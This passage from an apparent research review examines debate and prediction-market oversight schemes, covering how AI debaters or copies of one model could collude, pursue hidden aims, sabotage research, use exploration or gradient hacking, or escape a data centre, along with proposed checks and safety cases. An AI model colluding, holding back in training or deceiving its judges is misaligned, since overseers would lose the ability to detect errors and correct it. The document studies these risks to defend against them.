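Better instructions help some model judges. When Soumik combined reversed order, a scoring rubric and step-by-step reasoning, agreement with people's preferences rose by 11.5 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but not significantly for Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-4o. People's preferences are also biased, so closer agreement with them does not necessarily mean more accurate verdicts. Liu and colleagues suggest giving human judges checklists like those proposed for courtrooms, but have not tested them in debates.

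Developers can also train the judge to resist known tricks. Zhou mentions a reward model that Yulai Zhao and colleagues made resistant to trivial words and symbols that had fooled strong judges. But the errors that self-play produced were mistakes of substance, which a filter for particular words would not catch. Soumik says a specially trained judge may not judge material well if its training data did not cover it. To keep the judge up to date with debaters that are still learning, developers would need a continuing supply of questions with known answers.

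### Allowing for errors that nobody can locate

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues) warns that AI systems doing safety research will face many tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed, so some errors will go unnoticed. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) proposes a debate protocol for this situation, assuming that people are wrong on at most a small share ε of questions but that nobody knows which.

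The protocol lets the critic overwrite human answers on which a debate depends, up to a share ε of all questions. If the proposer can still win, its argument does not depend on any set of answers small enough to be the mistaken ones. With unlimited computing power, the proposer can win exactly when such an argument exists. Like the stability requirement in prover-estimator debate, this requirement excludes true conclusions that depend on a single judgement.

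The critic has to decide in advance which answers it would overwrite, but the full list would be too long to write out, so Irving suggests saving a copy of the critic at the start and asking it about one question at a time. Developers can test the copy on a random sample of questions to check that it does not reject too many. The copy must have planned for a great many questions before the debate begins, and Irving does not know how to avoid that.

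A harder problem is deciding which questions to count. People may be wrong on only 1 percent of the questions they normally encounter, but trained debaters could steer every dispute into that 1 percent. The judge would then be wrong every time, even though the assumption about ordinary questions was true.

In the comments on *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Wei Dai raised a related objection. Suppose the debate is about whether one program will ever stop running, but ε applies to questions about all programs. The answers relevant to that program are such a tiny share of the total that the critic could overwrite them all. An honest proposer would then lose unless it could prove its case without them.

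Wei Dai also asked how to measure ε on questions with no known answers. Irving replied that larger teams of experts with more time could sometimes give more accurate answers to compare against. Otherwise, developers might raise ε until the system stops making progress on useful work, then lower it slightly. That would base ε on how cautious the system can be while still making progress, which may be less cautious than people's actual error rate requires.

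## What if the contestants collude or have other aims?

All the schemes so far assume that each model acts to raise its own score. If two debaters stopped competing, even a judge that made no mistakes would learn little from them. If both aim to keep something from the judge, they can leave it out of their arguments, and neither has to defend a lie.

### What a coalition can gain

Zero-sum scoring is supposed to prevent collusion. The rewards in a debate always add up to 1, and the scores in Hudson's scheme add up to 0 for any number of predictors. No agreement among all the contestants can raise their total score, so the scoring gives them no common reason to cooperate.

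This reasoning fails if the contestants want something besides the score. Suppose two models both know that a bridge has a cracked support. Each earns 0.5 on average if both keep quiet, and a model that points out the crack earns 0.8. If each also values keeping the bridge open at v, on the same scale as the reward, then keeping quiet is worth 0.5 + v, which is better than exposing the crack whenever v is above 0.3. The rewards still add up to 1, and no one could detect the arrangement from them alone.

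Predictors face a smaller penalty in Othman and Sandholm's example, where action 1 succeeds 50 percent of the time and action 2 succeeds 25 percent of the time. A predictor that wants action 2 for some outside reason has to forecast a success rate slightly above 50 percent for it. Under the Brier rule, it expects to lose about 0.06 to an honest rival. If both predictors want action 2 and give the same false forecast, their scores cancel and neither loses anything. Either could still gain 0.06 by forecasting honestly, since the other's forecast would still get action 2 chosen. The arrangement therefore lasts only if at least one of them values action 2 at more than 0.06.

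Cooperation among some of the predictors can help the decision maker. Suppose ten predictors all claim that action 1 never works, and the decision maker averages their forecasts. No predictor can change the decision alone, but if six switch together to the true figure of 50 percent, the average rises to 30 percent. The decision maker then takes action 1, and the six gain while the other four lose. Hudson proves that averaging works with any number of predictors in a strong equilibrium, where no group can gain by changing its strategies together.

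A critique scheme gets the protection of zero-sum scoring only if the critic's reward rises when the proposer's falls, as in Wu and colleagues' game. CriticGPT was not trained that way. Planted bugs encouraged it to report flaws without making the models rivals, but only the kinds of flaw that people know how to plant.

### Would training break up a coalition?

Hudson raised the problem of collusion when first proposing the scheme. Competition works only if the models learn the goals that training is meant to teach, and models with other goals might agree on a compromise and pursue it together. Hudson thought this fairly unlikely for predictors, because colluding would require planning far ahead, and zero-sum scoring does not reward them for influencing which questions come later.

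A commenter replied that training removes behaviour that lowers reward, so if training works well, collusion can occur only rarely or in a sustained burst before it is removed. Ordinary supervised training adjusts the model directly towards better forecasts, so a model that kept doing badly on purpose would have to interfere with those adjustments, which is called gradient hacking. Reinforcement learning can reinforce only what the model tries, so a model could avoid being changed by never trying the behaviour that would earn more reward. This is called exploration hacking.

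The two sides make different assumptions about training. Hudson worries that a model can come out of training with a goal nobody intended and act on it. The commenter assumes that training corrects a model's behavior, whatever its goal, provided the model sometimes tries the higher-reward alternative. In the bridge debate, the reward of 0.8 can occur in training only if one debater occasionally mentions the crack.

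The commenter's argument also applies only to collusion that reduces reward. If two predictors give the same false forecast for an action nobody takes, they lose no reward, so training does not correct the forecast.

There is little direct evidence on whether contestants would collude or pursue other aims. Kenton and colleagues found that their proposer learned to ignore an instruction to hide errors, but they considered this a mild test. By contrast, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that some AI agents in a July 2026 security incident risked failing their own tasks to gather information for a larger group.

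The forum post *Collusion is just cooperation that you don't like* argues that collusion should not surprise anyone, because developers train agents to divide up large programming jobs, and the skills this takes are much the same whether or not people approve of the job. A commenter objected that collusion means a secret agreement, and that developers could probably train models to avoid such agreements if they accepted some loss of usefulness. Neither the post nor the comment was about models rewarded for beating each other, which might learn quite different habits.

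### Copies of one model

Two copies of a model can also coordinate without any agreement. If training has given one copy an unintended aim, the other has it too, and each can predict what the other will do. This problem is hard to avoid because there are good reasons to use copies in these schemes. Hudson's theorem requires predictors with the same knowledge, and prover-estimator debate requires an estimator with as much knowledge as the prover.

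Two predictors that give identical forecasts always score 0. A predictor that treats its copy's forecast as fixed still expects to gain by being more accurate. But if it reasons that the copy will give the same forecast it does, honesty and lying both score 0, and it can choose between them based on any outside aim. The same reasoning removes the incentive to mention the crack in the bridge debate. Two copies score 0.5 each whether both mention it or both keep quiet, and neither expects to be the only one that speaks.

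Under causal decision theory, a model treats its copy's choice as fixed. Hudson regards it as an open problem to ensure that models keep reasoning this way. Hudson's experiments built the assumption into training, but a more capable model might reason differently afterwards. Models from different developers might be less likely to share an aim, but using them would bring back the differences in knowledge that copies were meant to remove.

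### Winning a debate while pursuing another aim

A debater may be able to pursue another aim without colluding. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, distinguish a debater's task objective, such as winning, from its latent objective, which is any other effect it wants the debate to have. In their example, a debater arguing that a bridge is unsafe also wants to suggest that neglected maintenance caused the damage. If the bridge is unsafe, there may be many true points to make, and the debater can choose those that suggest poor maintenance. It then wins with a correct verdict, but the judge has also formed an opinion about the maintenance, which nobody debated.

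They describe the debater as maximizing

task performance + λ × latent effect,

where λ is the weight it gives to the latent objective and task performance must stay above an acceptable level. The more ways there are to win, the more room the debater has. Its opponent may not help, since it earns its reward by showing that the bridge is safe and gains nothing by correcting an impression about maintenance.

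Holland and colleagues analysed this freedom in the doubly-efficient debate protocol, where the proposer estimates how people would answer and the judge has to tolerate small errors. They found that a slight bias in the estimates barely affects who wins, but can reveal a good deal about the other matter over a long debate. A large bias reveals more at each step, but an honest opponent notices it and the proposer loses.

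They propose a consistency check as a remedy. The opponent may dispute a single estimate or challenge a series of recent ones for repeatedly erring in the same direction. If the opponent challenges a series, the judge compares all of it with human answers. Random errors largely cancel in the average, while a steady bias remains. When the claim under debate is true, an unbiased proposer still wins at least 60 percent of the time, and one whose bias is large enough for the check to detect wins less than 1 percent of the time. Checking a longer series exposes smaller biases but takes the judge more effort.

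The check limits one kind of influence, but others can still enter the transcript. It also requires a correct value for each estimate. When a debater chooses which of several true facts to mention, there is no correct average to compare its choices against. The results are theorems about an idealized protocol, so they don't show how often trained models would behave this way.

### Taking away the free choices

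The same freedom exists outside debates. *Unexploitable search*, a 2025 post from the UK AI Security Institute, gives the example of an AI adviser whose advice on experiments is sound as far as it goes but systematically leaves out things the researchers have overlooked. Each answer may earn a good reward while the pattern across answers serves another aim. The post proposes a further zero-sum game:

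1. The critic secretly chooses a category of answers to treat as harmful.
2. The proposer gives an answer.
3. If the answer is outside the category, the proposer wins.
4. If it is inside, the critic wins only if it can produce a similarly good answer outside the category.

The proposer doesn't know the category, so it does best to vary its choice among good answers instead of consistently favouring those that serve a hidden aim. The post assumes that every harmful answer has a harmless one of similar quality close to it. If so, a proposer with unlimited computing power would give harmless answers at least half the time.

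A commenter objected that half is far too low, and that the game might push a well-behaved model towards harmful answers. One of the researchers replied that a model giving varied, harmless answers would already be close to the equilibrium, and that a harmful model would find it hard to pursue the same aim across tasks. The commenter preferred to penalize a model for acting in ways that a person would be unlikely to act, but the researcher worried that this would limit the model to human ability. The researcher said a convincing test would be to train a model to write insecure code and see whether the game undoes it. Neither proposal has yet been tested this way.

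*Unexploitable search* acknowledges that collusion is possible in this game too, since a critic and proposer with the same unintended goal might avoid the strategies that training would otherwise reinforce.

### What a safety case would have to show

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what such an argument would need if a company used debate to train an AI agent for its own research. The agent would work in an offline data centre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and deliver something like a research paper. The developers would then reset the data centre. The sketch concentrates on the danger that the agent sabotages the research, for example by producing false results, and it rests on four claims:

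1. Training has brought the debaters close to the best possible play.
2. At that level of play, the agent gives wrong answers in only a small share of cases.
3. The share stays small after deployment.
4. The setting can tolerate that many errors.

A well-designed game helps mainly with the second claim. For the first, developers need evidence that the models explored honestly, meaning they did not avoid strategies that would have earned higher reward. Buhl and colleagues do not know how to get robust evidence of this, and they call that a major gap. One of their ideas is to freeze the proposer and keep training the critic. If the proposer's reward hardly falls, that is some evidence the proposer was not holding back. The test would be weaker evidence if the critic shared the proposer's aim and also held back.

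The second claim also depends on the judge. People could not judge every debate in training, so a model would simulate their judgement. That model might misrepresent human judgement on purpose, perhaps in collusion with the agent. Zero-sum scoring does not protect against this, because the judge is not one of the players. Developers could try to show that the judge model is incapable of such deception, but Buhl and colleagues are unsure this would work for a very capable judge.

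The third claim requires training to continue during deployment. A model might behave well in training and differently afterwards, either because the tasks have changed or because it was only pretending. Developers would therefore keep using debate to score every answer and action, and would retrain the model at regular intervals. Retraining cannot undo harm the model has already done, so this approach works only where a few bad actions do little damage.

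For the fourth claim, Buhl and colleagues treat every error as deliberate and compare the number of errors with the number the agent would need for sabotage. If it takes 10,000 actions in a run and 0.1 percent are bad, that gives 10 bad actions, well short of the target if sabotage needs 50 coordinated ones. But five such runs could produce enough if the agent carried a plan from one to the next. The resets are meant to prevent this, although Buhl and colleagues note that the runs might still coordinate without communicating, because they all use the same underlying model.

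The third and fourth claims fail where a single error could be catastrophic. Buhl and colleagues say the argument is not strong even in the low-stakes setting with the techniques available in 2025. They also define honesty as giving correct answers, so the second claim would not exclude a paper that was accurate but misleading. Debating the agent's individual actions as well as the finished paper would reduce this risk somewhat.

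*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises safety cases for AI alignment more broadly. In established safety-critical industries, engineers use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards, whereas the AI versions tend to justify a system after developers have built it. This criticism only partly applies to the debate sketch, which covers the choice of setting, the training and the period of use. However, the sketch examines only research sabotage in detail, and leaves the risks of malicious code and the agent escaping from the data centre to separate arguments.
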